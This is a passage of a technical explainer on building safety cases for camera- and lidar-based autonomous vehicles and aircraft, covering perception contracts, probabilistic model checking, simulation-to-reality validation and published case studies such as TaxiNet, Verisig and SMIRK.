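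In a case study with artificial data, Berk and colleagues found that if sensor errors were only weakly dependent, developers could feasibly demonstrate the reliability of a majority vote by testing. Berk et al. (2018) then listed measuring the dependence between sensor technologies among the problems not yet fully solved. One obstacle is the cost of labelling recordings with the true situation. In *Redundant Sensor-Based Perception Sensor Reliability Estimation from Field Tests without Reference Truth*, Kryda, Qiu and colleagues (2023) tried to avoid labelling by comparing redundant sensors with each other on recordings from Waymo, a robotaxi company. Their estimates of each sensor's reliability were close, but not robust to changes in the method's settings.

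For the shuttle, the safest course is to estimate the joint miss rate directly from labelled recordings and use that figure in claim 2, even though it will be much higher than the product of the two channels' separate miss rates. The developers also have to choose how to combine the channels. If the shuttle brakes whenever either channel reports a pedestrian, a miss requires both to fail, but a ghost in either one stops the vehicle. Two channels that each produce a ghost in one case in 10,000 would cause about twice as many false stops as one channel, and each false stop puts standing passengers at risk.

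A vehicle can also lose redundancy without anyone noticing. Possenti and colleagues observe that software that combines sensor data can mask a degraded sensor without identifying it. If mud covers the camera and the shuttle drives on with its lidar alone, the chance of missing a pedestrian rises to 1 in 10,000, even if the two channels were independent when both worked.

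## Deriving a safety claim from the two models

To show that the shuttle stops, engineers have to analyze the bound on perception error and the list of what pedestrians may do together with the control loop, working out step by step where the shuttle can end up. Neither model is enough on its own. The result is a proof that the shuttle stays safe while the bounds hold if both models are bounds, or a probability of harm if they are probabilistic.

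### Perception contracts

A perception contract is a bound on perception error that is tight enough for a safety proof and that engineers check against data. Let R be a set of safe states, such as those in which the shuttle can still stop a metre short of the pedestrian, and let M(x) be the set of estimates that the contract allows when the true state is x. The contract has to meet two conditions:

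- Conformance: for every x in R and every w that the environment model allows, the estimate h(g(x, w)) is in M(x).
- Correctness: for every x in R, every x̂ in M(x) and every such w, the next state f(x, π(x̂), w) is also in R.

If both conditions hold and the shuttle starts in R, it is still in R at the next moment. The same reasoning applies at each moment after that, so the shuttle never leaves R. Engineers can prove correctness, which is a claim about brakes and driving rules. In practice they test conformance on data, because it is a claim about a neural network and everything its camera might see.

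For the shuttle in the argument tree, a contract that allows distance errors of up to half a metre is correct, because the braking calculation includes that margin. A contract that allows errors of 2 metres to accommodate heavy rain is incorrect, no matter how well the software conforms to it.

Engineers can also work backwards from the safety requirement to the errors that the vehicle can tolerate. Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, did this for TaxiNet, the neural network in an experimental Boeing system that steers aircraft along taxiways. From a camera image, TaxiNet estimates the plane's distance from the centre line and the angle between its heading and the line. The plane must stay within 8 metres of the line and 35 degrees of its direction. The reasoning follows an assume-guarantee rule:

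⟨A, C, P⟩ and ⟨true, N, A⟩ ⇒ ⟨true, C ‖ N, P⟩.

C is the controller and the aircraft's dynamics, N is the camera and the network, P is the safety property, and ‖ means the two parts run together. ⟨A, C, P⟩ means C guarantees P in any system that satisfies the assumption A, and "true" means there is no assumption.

Software then calculates the weakest A, which permits every sequence of estimates that keeps the plane safe. It works backwards from the unsafe states to the estimates that would lead there, without examining the network. The coarsest version divides position and heading into three bands each. One of its rules applies when the plane is 2.7 to 8 metres right of the line and pointing at least 12 degrees further right. The network may then wrongly place the plane near the line or wrongly report that it is heading roughly straight, but it must not make both mistakes at once. Either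 mistake alone would still count as an error in an ordinary accuracy score. The project's industrial partner used such rules to help write requirements for the network.

The remaining half of the rule is to show that the camera and network satisfy A. Păsăreanu and colleagues consider a formal proof infeasible and propose a runtime monitor that compares the network's estimates with A. The monitor kept the modelled plane safe. But the probability that the network violates A at some point approached 1 as the trip became longer, so the monitor would almost certainly have to intervene on a long enough taxiway.

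### Landing an aircraft by camera

In *Refining Perception Contracts*, Li and colleagues fitted contracts to data for a camera-based aircraft landing system intended for airports without expensive landing instruments. The simulated aircraft begins 2.3 kilometres from the touchdown point and 120 metres up. A neural network finds key points on the runway in each image, and a geometric calculation converts them into the aircraft's position and angle. To be safe, the aircraft must stay inside a series of boxes that shrink towards the runway.

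The environment model has two quantities, the brightness of the ambient light and the angle of the sun. The algorithm does not treat their ranges as fixed:

1. It fits a contract to estimates from the full range of light conditions.
2. It calculates every state the aircraft could reach if its estimates were anywhere within the contract.
3. If some of these states are outside the boxes, it splits the starting positions into smaller groups, removes light conditions in which perception performs badly, and fits a new contract.
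4. It stops when the proof succeeds, or when all the states reachable from some group of starting positions are outside the boxes at some moment, which it reports as a counterexample.

A successful run produces a restriction on the ODD as well as a contract. For one set of starting positions, the proof succeeded after 12 rounds. By then the algorithm had excluded much of the dimmest and brightest lighting from the ODD, along with a patch of nearly normal lighting in which glare from the sun hid the runway's key points. Some fairly dim conditions remained because the sun made up for the weak ambient light. An engineer writing the ODD by hand could easily have set a simple brightness limit and missed both effects.

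Simulations agreed with the result. All 30 landings under the remaining conditions were safe, while 8 of 10 landings under the removed conditions left the boxes. For another set of starting positions, the algorithm returned a counterexample, and all 30 landings simulated from it failed.

However, the correctness proof assumes that every estimate is within the contract, and the contract covered only 92.4 per cent of the estimates used to fit it. During the 30 safe landings, about 410 of 30,000 estimates fell outside it, an average of 14 per landing. One aircraft also left the region it had been proved to stay within, although it stayed inside the boxes. The safe landings are useful evidence, but they do not follow from the proof. They are also a small sample, since a system that failed one landing in twenty would still complete 30 in a row about a fifth of the time. A safety case would also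 need to claim that errors outside the contract are too small or too brief to matter.

Raising the coverage makes the proof harder. *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (2025) shows this for an aircraft taxiing controller by recalculating the region of guaranteed safety as the share of perception errors covered increases. Covering a wider range of errors can only shrink that region. Li and colleagues had to accept much lower coverage in their other study, of a racing drone that flies through gates in fog and poor light. They aimed for 70 per cent and reached 72.4 per cent. All 20 flights in the approved conditions were safe, and 19 of 20 flights outside them failed. Because more than a quarter of the sampled estimates fell outside the contract, the flights are again better evidence than the proof.

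### Using a contract while driving

Miao and colleagues' method makes a car act on the most dangerous state consistent with its estimate, and they proved that this correction keeps the car safe. The proof requires that the true state is in the set of possible states, and that any action safe in a more dangerous state is also safe in a less dangerous one. Braking naturally fits the second requirement, because braking early enough for a pedestrian at 8 metres is also early enough for one at 10. The requirement is harder to meet for steering, because if a car might be near either edge of its lane, steering away from one edge takes it towards the other.

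Miao and colleagues tested 54 scenarios, one for each combination of three roads, six kinds of weather and three steering controllers. When the controllers received the true state, the car was safe in all 54. With the real perception software, it was safe only in the nine clear-weather scenarios, so perception errors caused the 45 failures that the correction had to address. On separate test data, the learned set contained the true state 91.2 per cent of the time.

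The controller also affected their results. Of the 12 scenarios that the correction could not make safe, nine involved one steering controller, three involved another and none involved the third, although all three used the same perception software and correction. A contract validated with one controller may therefore be poor evidence for another. Scarbro and Mangal (2026), in *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, describe one possible reason. A new controller takes the vehicle into different states, so the mix of easy and difficult images changes even if the error rate in each state stays the same. They distinguish this from a change in the error rates themselves, as when the shuttle moves to a darker campus. Error rates recorded separately for each state remain valid when the controller changes, but not when a change in the surroundings alters them.

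A conformal bound can fail in both cases, because its guarantee holds only if future data resemble the calibration data. *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues, 2025) describes a guard for TaxiNet built on such bounds. The network outputs a set of possible states, and the plane may take only actions that are safe in all of them. With this guard, the plane was less likely to reach an unsafe state than with a guard that trusted the network's single best estimate. The intended guarantee is local, meaning that after each action a safe course should very probably still exist, provided that perception is perfect from then on.

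Small risks also add up over a trip. Even for perfect perception, their bound on the probability of harm in n steps is

1 − (1 − λ)ⁿ,

where λ is the risk that the guard tolerates at each step. With λ at 1 per cent, the bound after 100 steps is 63 per cent. The guard can also run out of permitted actions, in which case the plane has to stop or return control to a pilot.

### From error rates to a chance of harm

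To calculate a chance of harm directly, engineers can treat the whole loop as a Markov chain. Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, did this for TaxiNet. They replaced the camera and the network with confusion matrices from 11,108 labelled images. The matrix for heading gives these probabilities:

| True heading | Estimated straight | Estimated left | Estimated right |
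|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 67.5% | 30.4% | 2.1% |
| Left | 4.3% | 95.7% | 0% |
| Right | 37.7% | 10.7% | 51.6% |

A similar matrix covers position. At each step, the model draws estimates of position and heading, looks up the controller's command for them, and moves the plane to its next state. PRISM, a probabilistic model checker, adds up the probabilities of all paths that lead to an unsafe state.

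The risk over the first two steps can be worked out by hand from the published probabilities. The plane starts on the centre line, pointing straight. It has only a 61 per cent chance of receiving the correct command, which is to go straight. It has a 27 per cent chance of turning right, mostly because the network wrongly detects that it is pointing left. If it turns right, it is then to the right of the line and pointing right, and has a 3.7 per cent chance of turning right again because of further errors, past the 35-degree limit. The chance of an unsafe heading within two steps is therefore 0.27 × 0.037, or about 1 per cent. PRISM can do the same calculation for 30 steps in less than a tenth of a second.

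This example shows how to calculate a probability of harm from a table of errors and identify which errors contribute most. Here, developers would reduce that probability most by correcting the network's tendency to report "left" for a plane that is pointing straight. The numbers are not forecasts for a real aircraft, because the model has only five bands for position and three for heading, and a single command can move the plane from one band to the next.

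Păsăreanu and colleagues also modelled a guard that inspects values inside the network and rejects images that resemble past failures. If it rejects an image, the system takes another, and after ten rejections in a row it aborts. The guard accepted 82.1 per cent of the images. Using the error rates for accepted images lowers the two-step probability from about 1 per cent to 0.4 per cent. The model treats rejections as independent, so it predicts an abort only once in about 30 million attempts. But if the guard rejects one image because of low sun, it will probably reject the next too, so aborts would be more common than the model predicts.

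The whole analysis depends on a similar assumption, that the images are independent samples from conditions that do not change. Păsăreanu and colleagues state this assumption and call relaxing it a challenge for future research. They also tried to calculate confidence intervals for the final probabilities, to allow for the limited number of images, but the calculation could not get beyond four steps within two hours.

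*Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) keeps a small taxiing network in the loop it verifies, and trains a stochastic model to generate the network's inputs. Here, "world model" means the trained model, not the vehicle's picture of its surroundings. With this approach, developers don't need an error table, but they have to show that the generated inputs are faithful to real ones.

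### A guarantee inside a guarantee

Peper and colleagues address both weaknesses of the TaxiNet calculation, the limited data and the possible change of surroundings. The intervals that they estimate for the error rates lead to three probabilities:

- 1 − α is the confidence that the intervals contain the true error rates. To calculate the intervals, engineers divide the possible states into tiles and record estimates in each tile.
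- 1 − β is the lowest probability of a safe trip that a model checker finds for any error rates within the intervals.
- 1 − γ is the probability, given data from a new environment, that the error rates there are within the same intervals.

The first two give a nested guarantee:

Pr[ Pr(a trip is safe) ≥ 1 − β ] ≥ 1 − α.

The inner probability is over trips, and the outer one is over the data. With α at 0.05, if engineers repeated the data collection many times, the stated safety level would be correct in at least 95 per cent of the repetitions. The 95 per cent is not the share of trips that are safe. For a new environment, 1 − γ replaces 1 − α.

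In Peper and colleagues' synthetic task, a simulated vehicle crosses a 12-by-12-unit square towards a target whose position it can only estimate. It must come within 2 units of the target in fewer than 100 steps and avoid barriers on two sides. They used 576 tiles with 200 estimates in each. At 95 per cent confidence, the verified probability of a safe trip ranged from 0.69 to 0.84 across ten starting points, and it was highest for the point closest to the target.

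The vehicle succeeded in every simulated trip under unchanged conditions, so the guarantee is very cautious. Much of that caution comes from the tiles, because the model checker may assume the worst position within each one. In a separate test of the same vehicle, the verified probability was 0.036 with tiles 1 unit wide, 0.695 with tiles 0.75 units wide, and 0.9998 with tiles 0.5 units wide. The results for the ten starting points were also based on 0.5-unit tiles, and the paper does not explain why they were so much lower. A reviewer who receives a low figure from this method should ask how much of it is due to the grid.

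To test the third step, Peper and colleagues added a constant offset to the vehicle's estimates. In ten altered environments the success rate fell to between 2.5 and 50.5 per cent, and the method's confidence was zero in each. In four datasets from the original environment, its confidence was between 0.65 and 0.78. The separation is clear, but Peper and colleagues excluded smaller offsets because they could not say conclusively whether the resulting environments were inside or outside the model. For the shuttle, a slowly fading headlamp would probably produce a change of that kind.

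These experiments also depart from the theorem in how they combine the confidences calculated for each tile. The theorem uses the lowest value, which is the most conservative choice. The experiments use the median, because tiles with little data can make the lowest value misleadingly small. But the median can be high even if almost half the tiles fit poorly, and for the shuttle those might be all the tiles on one dark stretch of road. Even the lowest value can be too optimistic, because the proof requires every tile to fit at once. If each of 576 tiles had an independent 99.9 per cent chance of fitting, the chance that all of them did would be only 56 per cent.

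Peper and colleagues suggest focusing the check on the most probable states. This would use data more efficiently, provided developers do not neglect rare states where a mistake is especially dangerous. Model size is another obstacle. The simple synthetic task already needed about 16,000 transitions, and a road with several moving pedestrians would need far more.

Scarbro and Mangal use similar intervals in a guard that checks actions while a system is running. The guard permits an action only if it is probably safe for every set of error rates within the intervals, given everything the system has observed so far. They tested it on TaxiNet and three other simulated tasks, where it improved safety over existing guards. The version with a full guarantee was too slow for the largest models, and the faster version does not have the same guarantee.

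### The shuttle's chance of a collision

A simple calculation with invented figures shows which inputs matter most. Suppose the operator moves the shuttle to a faster road, where it travels at 10 m/s (36 km/h), and fits stronger brakes. It takes 0.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 5 m/s², so its stopping distance is

10 × 0.5 + 10² / (2 × 5) = 15 metres.

The detector can recognise a pedestrian from 35 metres away. The shuttle therefore has 20 metres, or 2 seconds, to detect him. At 10 frames a second, this is 20 frames. Suppose the detector misses him in 10 per cent of frames and one detection is enough to start braking.

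| Assumptions | Calculation | Chance of a collision per encounter |
|---|---|---|
| Misses are independent, and the brakes perform as specified | 0.1²⁰ | 10⁻²⁰ |
| One pedestrian in 10,000 is missed in every frame | 10⁻²⁰ + 10⁻⁴ | About 10⁻⁴ |
| In addition, the road has less grip than assumed in one encounter in 1,000 | 10⁻²⁰ + 10⁻⁴ + 10⁻³ | At most about 1.1 × 10⁻³ |

The last figure is an upper limit because it counts every encounter on a slippery road as a collision. Adding the probabilities is valid even if the causes are related, as when rain both hides pedestrians and reduces grip.

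The result depends mostly on the assumptions. If the developers reduce the detector's miss rate from 10 to 5 per cent of frames, the first figure falls from 10⁻²⁰ to about 10⁻²⁶, but the last does not change noticeably. If they halve the share of encounters with poor grip, perhaps by keeping the shuttle indoors on icy mornings, the last figure falls to 6 × 10⁻⁴. A safety case that presented only the first row would give a figure too low by a factor of about 10¹⁷.

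The last row still underestimates the risk from ordinary misses because it treats them as independent. If a miss is followed by another miss 80 per cent of the time, as in the earlier model of clustered errors, and the overall miss rate stays at 10 per cent, the probability of missing all 20 frames is 0.1 × 0.8¹⁹, or about 1.4 × 10⁻³. The total limit then rises to 2.5 × 10⁻³.

All these figures also hold only if the pedestrian is visible and in the shuttle's path from 35 metres away. If he steps out from behind a parked van 12 metres ahead and stays in the path, the shuttle hits him even if the detector never misses a frame. Testing the detector would not reveal this problem, because where pedestrians appear is part of the environment model. At half the speed, the shuttle would need only 5 metres to stop.

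### Proofs as evidence in the case

In the shuttle's argument tree, a proof that braking is safe under a perception contract belongs under claim 3, and the conformance tests belong under claim 2. Developers usually put such a proof in a document that the argument cites. If somebody later changes the braking software, the proof may no longer apply, and the tree won't show it.

Isabelle/SACM lets engineers write an assurance case inside Isabelle, a proof assistant that checks every step of a mathematical proof. SACM, the Structured Assurance Case Metamodel, is a standard format for representing claims, arguments and evidence as data. Engineers can link a claim directly to the theorem that supports it, and Isabelle checks that the case is well formed. If a change to the model breaks a proof, Isabelle reports the failure when it next checks the case.

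*Formal Model-Based Assurance Cases in Isabelle/SACM* (Foster, Nemouchi and colleagues, 2020) applies the tool to part of the assurance case for an autonomous underwater vehicle. The team modelled the vehicle's safety controller as a state machine, brought the model into Isabelle and used it to show that the controller met its requirements. They also added the metric system of units to Isabelle, so that it can reject a formula that adds metres to seconds. Such mistakes are easy to make when several teams contribute to one case.

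Machine checking removes most doubt about the logic, but people still have to judge whether the theorem describes the real vehicle. The formal requirement may not capture what the English one meant. For example, "stops in time" could become a theorem about the front bumper that ignores an open door. The model may also leave out something physical, such as brakes that fade after a long descent. Isabelle would accept an assumed maximum pedestrian speed of either 3 m/s or 12 m/s, because it doesn't check whether the number is realistic. In the formula that carries a proof over to the real system, developers can prove Ĝ in Isabelle, but they have to support A with other evidence.

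For the faster shuttle, they could turn each condition in the calculation into a claim of its own:

| Condition in the calculation | Evidence that could support it |
|---|---|
| The shuttle brakes at 5 m/s² | Brake tests on the route in rain, on wet leaves and with a full load |
| It reacts within 0.5 seconds | Timing records from crowded scenes, when the computer has most to process |
| Pedestrians are visible from 35 metres | A survey of parked vehicles, hedges and bends along the route |
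| One detection starts the brakes | Inspection and tests of the tracking and planning software |
| The detector persistently misses at most one pedestrian in 10,000 | Recordings of tens of thousands of different people, including unusual clothing and postures |

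## Checking simulated worlds and sensors against reality

Some evidence for the faster shuttle, such as brake tests on wet leaves, has to come from the real vehicle. But its developers cannot safely test it with thousands of people running in front of it, so most of their evidence about dangerous encounters will come from simulation. Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026), in *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing*, point out that simulation lets engineers repeat a rare situation exactly and run many copies at once without harming anyone. Engineers can also rerun the tests after a software change, since the change may make older evidence obsolete.

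If a simulator creates problems that do not exist on the road, engineers waste time on false alarms. A simulator that is easier than real driving is a greater danger to a safety argument, because the vehicle passes tests that it would fail on the road. Lambertenghi and colleagues call this false confidence.

### What has to match

Before a simulated crash rate can support a claim about the route, the mix of scenarios has to match the operational profile. Testers deliberately run dangerous scenarios more often than they occur, so they have to weight the results. In an invented example, half of the simulated encounters involve a pedestrian stepping out from behind a van. The shuttle hits 2 per cent of these people and 0.01 per cent of everyone else, for a raw crash rate of about 1 per cent. If only one real encounter in 100 is of this kind, the expected rate on the route is

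0.01 × 0.02 + 0.99 × 0.0001,

or about 0.03 per cent. If the true share is five in 100, the rate is 0.11 per cent, almost four times as high, although nothing in the simulator has changed.

Simulated sensors also have to make the same kinds of error as real ones, and other road users have to react realistically. In a replayed recording, a pedestrian follows the same path whatever the shuttle does. A real person might hurry across when the shuttle slows down, or step back when it does not. If simulated pedestrians always stepped back, the simulation would miss collisions. The developers could check how realistic the reactions are by comparing the gaps pedestrians accept when crossing in front of the real shuttle and the simulated one.

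Published studies rarely check all of this together. Lambertenghi and colleagues reviewed 235 studies that measure the gap between simulation and reality or try to reduce it. Of these, 107 compared sensor readings or perception results, but only 34 reported safety outcomes such as collisions. Only three covered all four of the review's categories, which were perception, driving behaviour, vehicle dynamics and safety outcomes. Even those three may not show whether an error in the simulated sensor changes a test result.

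### Validating a sensor model

To validate a sensor model, engineers compare it with real recordings in several steps:

1. They drive a real scenario and record the sensor's readings, along with the true positions of all the road users from a more accurate reference system.
2. They re-create the scenario in the simulator from those positions.
3. They compare the raw signals, such as the number and position of lidar points on each object.
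4. They run the same perception software on both sets of readings and compare the objects it detects.
5. They run the complete driving system in both worlds and compare what the vehicle does.
6. They state the remaining error and the conditions in which they measured it.

In *A Multi-Layered Approach for Measuring the Simulation-to-Reality Gap of Radar Perception* (2021), Ngo, Bauer and Resch carried out the first four steps for radar at the engineering company Bosch. They fitted vehicles with precise satellite positioning and motion sensors, drove them on a proving ground, and re-created the drives in simulation with three radar models. The first was an "ideal" model that made no measurement errors, the second had learned from real measurements, and the third traced the paths of radar rays. The table gives some results for a car driving a figure of eight. The scores are on a normalised scale,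 so they can only rank the models.

| Comparison with the real radar | Ideal | Learned | Ray-traced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance between real and simulated points (lower is better) | 0.38 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| Difference in the number of points (lower is better) | 0.44 | 0.30 | 0.06 |
| Overlap between the tracked outlines of the car (higher is better) | 0.55 | 0.35 | 0.35 |

The ideal model had the least realistic signal but the best overlap. The tracking software works well on both real radar data and error-free data. A team that compared only the tracked objects might therefore choose the ideal model, which would be useless for testing how the vehicle handles radar errors. Ngo and colleagues weight all the levels equally in a single score, but acknowledge that different uses may need different weights. The gaps were larger in scenarios with several vehicles, probably because the simple models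 left out effects such as signals bouncing off more than one object.

Huch, Scalerandi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying the LiDAR Sim-to-Real Domain Shift*, made a similar comparison for lidar. They took recordings of driverless race cars in Las Vegas and replayed the runs in a simulator using the cars' satellite positions. They trained copies of a detector on either real or simulated scans and tested each copy on both kinds. The scores below are average precision, which is higher when a detector finds more of the vehicles and reports fewer false ones. A detection counts as correct only if its box overlaps the true one by at least 70 per cent.

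| Detector trained on | Score on simulated scans | Score on real scans |
|---|---|---|
| Real scans | 62.5% | 52.0% |
| Simulated scans | 96.8% | 38.2% |

The top row matters most for a safety case, because developers normally test a detector trained on real data. The simulator overstated that detector's score by 10.5 percentage points. The bottom row shows the risk of training and testing in the same simulator, where the detector scored 96.8 per cent but only 38.2 per cent on real data.

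The simulated scans were too clean, with an average of 251 lidar points on each car, compared with 219 in reality, and less noise at long range. When Huch and colleagues added random distance errors with a standard deviation of 2 centimetres to the training scans, the detector's score on real scans rose from 38.2 to 41.6 per cent. Removing a fifth of the points from every scan did not help, perhaps because real lidars lose points in particular places, such as on dark tyres.

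Part of the measured gap came from errors in the reference data. The satellite positions and lidar scans were not synchronised, and in one frame the labelled box was about 0.8 metres out of place. Huch and colleagues say that such errors were more common at long range and lowered the real scores there. To show that distance errors stay below half a metre, the shuttle's developers need a much more accurate reference system.

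Simpler checks can rule out a bad sensor model early. *A Lightweight Method for Validating Simulated LiDAR Configurations Based on Point Density* (2026) compares how the number of lidar points on an object falls with distance in simulated and real scans. The method is meant to complement tests of the driving system. Weather needs a separate comparison with real conditions, because a rain machine or rain model can give repeatable results that don't match real rain. *From Nominal Intensity to Equivalent Rainfall* (2026) makes this point about simulated test conditions in general and calls for validating them against real data.

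### Comparing what the vehicle does

A difference in sensor readings matters to the safety case if it changes what the vehicle does. Lambertenghi and colleagues observe that better images may not change how a vehicle drives, while a small timing error can reverse a result near a braking threshold. If a simulated camera delivers its image a tenth of a second too early, the shuttle, travelling at 5 metres per second, has an extra half metre to stop.

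Developers can look for differences between simulation and reality by running the same scenarios in both. The University of Michigan's Mcity test track has an open-source digital copy, which *Generative AI for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes as a way to try scenarios virtually before repeating them on the 32-acre track. *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* (Lambertenghi, 2025) compares pure simulation, real driving and two mixtures of them, using a small physical vehicle and its digital copy. In one mixture, a physical vehicle drives while its software responds to a virtual scene. This setup can separate errors in the simulated brakes from errors in the simulated sensors.

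Lambertenghi and colleagues recommend reporting how often the two worlds disagree in each direction. For the shuttle, 200 paired tests might give these invented results:

| | Passes on the track | Fails on the track |
|---|---|---|
| Passes in simulation | 180 | 4 |
| Fails in simulation | 6 | 10 |

The simulator's results match the track results in 95 per cent of the tests, but the simulator misses four of the 14 real failures, or 29 per cent. A reviewer who saw only the overall agreement would trust the simulator too much.

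A large reported improvement in a simulator's accuracy can still leave too much error to support a safety claim. *R-CARLA* (2025) describes a racing simulator whose digital track and sensor simulation reduced the gap to reality by 81 per cent. Whether the remaining 19 per cent is acceptable depends on the claim. If a shuttle's real stopping position can be up to 0.3 metres further forward than the simulated one, it must stop at least 1.3 metres from an obstacle in simulation to support a claim that it really stops at least 1 metre away. Running more simulations would not reduce this margin, because every run has the same modelling error.

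### A verified racing car that crashed

A mathematical proof can also fail in practice if its sensor model lacks a type of error. Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues (2019), in *Case Study*, trained neural networks to steer a small racing car around a right-angled bend in a hallway. Each network received lidar readings and chose a steering angle. The lidar model was simple geometry. If a wall is at a perpendicular distance d and a ray points at an angle α from the perpendicular, the reading is

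y = d / cos α,

up to a maximum of 5 metres. The model assumed that every ray returned the correct distance.

The car started anywhere in a 20-centimetre range across the middle of the hallway and drove for seven seconds, at up to about 2.4 metres per second. Ivanov and colleagues used a verification tool called Verisig to try to prove that the car would never come within 0.3 metres of a wall. Verisig could not handle all 1,081 rays of the real lidar, so the main experiments used 21. The team trained 12 controllers of this kind, six with the learning algorithm DDPG and six with TD3. Verisig completed the proof for seven of them. For the other five, the tool ran out of time or crashed, so it is unknown whether those controllers were safe in the model.

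They then took the real car to a hallway of the same size. They first covered most of the reflective surfaces and drove the car ten times with each controller, then did ten more runs with each in the unmodified hallway. A ray that bounces off a shiny surface may not return, and the car then receives a reading as if there were no wall in that direction. These are the totals from the published results for each controller:

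| Controllers | Crashes with reflective surfaces covered | Crashes with them uncovered |
|---|---|---|
| All 12 | 11 of 120 runs | 44 of 120 runs |
| The 7 with a completed proof | 6 of 70 | 23 of 70 |
| The 5 without one | 5 of 50 | 21 of 50 |
| The 6 trained with DDPG | 6 of 60 | 38 of 60 |
| The 6 trained with TD3 | 5 of 60 | 6 of 60 |

Uncovering the surfaces quadrupled the number of crashes. One controller with a completed proof crashed in all ten runs with the surfaces uncovered, compared with one of ten with them covered. The proof was about a car whose lidar never misses a wall. Its guarantee about that model was true, but one of the assumptions in the formula that carries the proof over to the real system was false.

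Ivanov and colleagues conclude that verification was strongly correlated with safe driving when the surfaces were covered. The totals only weakly support this, because controllers without a completed proof did almost as well. The learning algorithm made much more difference once the surfaces were uncovered. There was some sign of this in the verification results. To complete its proofs, Verisig had to divide the starting range into 0.2-centimetre slices for the DDPG controllers but could use 0.5-centimetre slices for the TD3 ones, which suggests that the DDPG controllers were more sensitive to small changes in their input. A safety case that recorded only that a controller was verified would omit this difference.

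After the crashes, the team simulated the missing error by removing five rays near the bend. Two DDPG controllers then drove safely in 24 and 51 per cent of simulated runs, and two TD3 controllers in 75 and 83 per cent. This broadly matched their order in the real hallway. Engineers can therefore model reflections once they know about them, although Ivanov and colleagues could not train a controller that handled them reliably. *Data-Driven Modeling and Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems* (2023) studies the same car and treats the reflections as adversarial noise, because they appear as gaps in the surroundings. The shuttle's developers could look for similar gaps by recording lidar scans beside glass doors and polished cars before starting a proof.

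### SMIRK, a complete case inside a simulator

Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) published the software, test data and full safety case for SMIRK, a pedestrian emergency-braking system, in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*. They followed AMLAS, a University of York method for assuring machine-learning components, which calls for 34 items such as requirements, data sets and test logs. SMIRK is useful to study because few companies publish a full safety case.

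When SMIRK's radar detects an object less than four seconds from a collision, a neural network checks the camera image for a pedestrian. A second network rejects images that do not resemble the training data, to prevent unnecessary braking. The car brakes if the first network finds a pedestrian and the second accepts the image. The ODD is deliberately narrow: a rural road in clear daylight, a top speed of 70 km/h, no other traffic, and at most one pedestrian, who moves in a straight line at constant speed.

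Borg and colleagues tested the whole SMIRK system in 25 simulated encounters with pedestrians, chosen from 2,430 combinations of conditions so that every pair of conditions occurred at least once. SMIRK started braking at the first possible moment in all 25 and avoided a collision in 23. In one collision, a pedestrian ran towards the car from 20 metres away while the car was travelling at 16 metres per second, and braking barely slowed the car. In the other, braking slowed the car from 11 to about 3 metres per second before impact. Neither collision violated SMIRK's main requirement, which was only to brake when a collision was imminent. SMIRK also ignored all 13 non-human objects, which were simple shapes such as cones and cubes.

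On 158,066 test images from within 80 metres, the second network reduced false detections from 330 to 23 but increased missed pedestrians from 210 to 2,972. Of the 2,762 additional misses, 2,546 were of one figure, a male road worker. The networks had been trained on three figures in casual or business clothes, so the filter probably treated his working clothes as abnormal. Under SMIRK's rules, an object that the filter has rejected once stays rejected, so a single wrong rejection could prevent braking for the rest of an encounter. This did not happen in the four braking tests with the road worker. SMIRK still met its limit of 7 per cent missed pedestrians within 50 metres, because the limit applied to all pedestrians together.

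The complete test set had almost 209,000 images but only three human figures, so it is much better evidence about those figures at different distances and angles than about people in general. Borg and colleagues acknowledge the same problem with objects that are not pedestrians. Nothing appears in the simulator unless somebody adds it to a script, so SMIRK never had to distinguish a person from a bin or a road sign.

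Borg and colleagues claim enough evidence for the machine-learning component within this ODD, but they state that nobody should use SMIRK in a real vehicle. They did not systematically analyse how the case would carry over to one, though they expect the requirements to remain useful and the arguments about data and deployment to change the most. The radar would also need more work, because they gave every pedestrian the same radar signature and every other shape the same simple spherical one.

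### Simulation in the UN rules

In January 2026, a UN working party forwarded two draft rules on automated driving, a UN Regulation and a Global Technical Regulation, for a vote in June. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) summarizes the Global Technical Regulation, which requires manufacturers to combine simulation with track tests and real-world tests, and to document a safety case.

A guidance document explains the draft rules without adding obligations. According to GlobalAutoRegs, it covers "simulation credibility frameworks", which are methods for showing that a simulation is good enough for its intended use. The European Commission proposed some of the guidance in April 2026. Under the Commission's proposal, assessors may use simulation for their own confirmatory tests, but these should stay within the simulation tools' scope and capability. For example, an assessor should not use a simulator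 validated only on dry roads to confirm that the shuttle stops in snow.

The Commission also proposes that tests include a sufficiently broad range of the behaviour of other road users in the ODD. Many simulated encounters with the same compliant pedestrian would do little to meet this standard. Assessors can judge coverage by considering the operating environment, the driving skills required, the types of scenario and the rules of the road together, because none of these is enough alone.

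Earlier UN guidelines set objectives for evaluating simulation tools, but Lambertenghi and colleagues say that researchers still need to turn such objectives into measurable criteria for particular claims. For the shuttle, a useful criterion might be that real and simulated stopping positions differ by no more than 0.3 metres, checked separately for dry and wet roads.

### Simulators that learn from recordings

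In a conventional simulator, engineers write the equations for lidar rays and the rules for pedestrians. Newer simulators learn both from recorded driving. Such a simulator takes recent camera images and the vehicle's next action, and generates images of what might follow. The vehicle responds, and the simulator generates the next images, so the test runs in a closed loop. One example, GAIA-2, which the driving company Wayve introduced in 2025, generates matching views for several cameras. Researchers call these simulators "world models", but they are separate from the world model inside the vehicle.

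Learned simulators can make scenes look more realistic, but those scenes may still show the wrong events. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) warn in *Rethinking World Models for Safety-Critical Embodied Systems* that training for likely or visually accurate futures can suppress the unlikely ones that matter most. For example, a clear road may be the most probable continuation of a scene, but whether it is safe to accelerate depends on whether a pedestrian is hidden behind a van.

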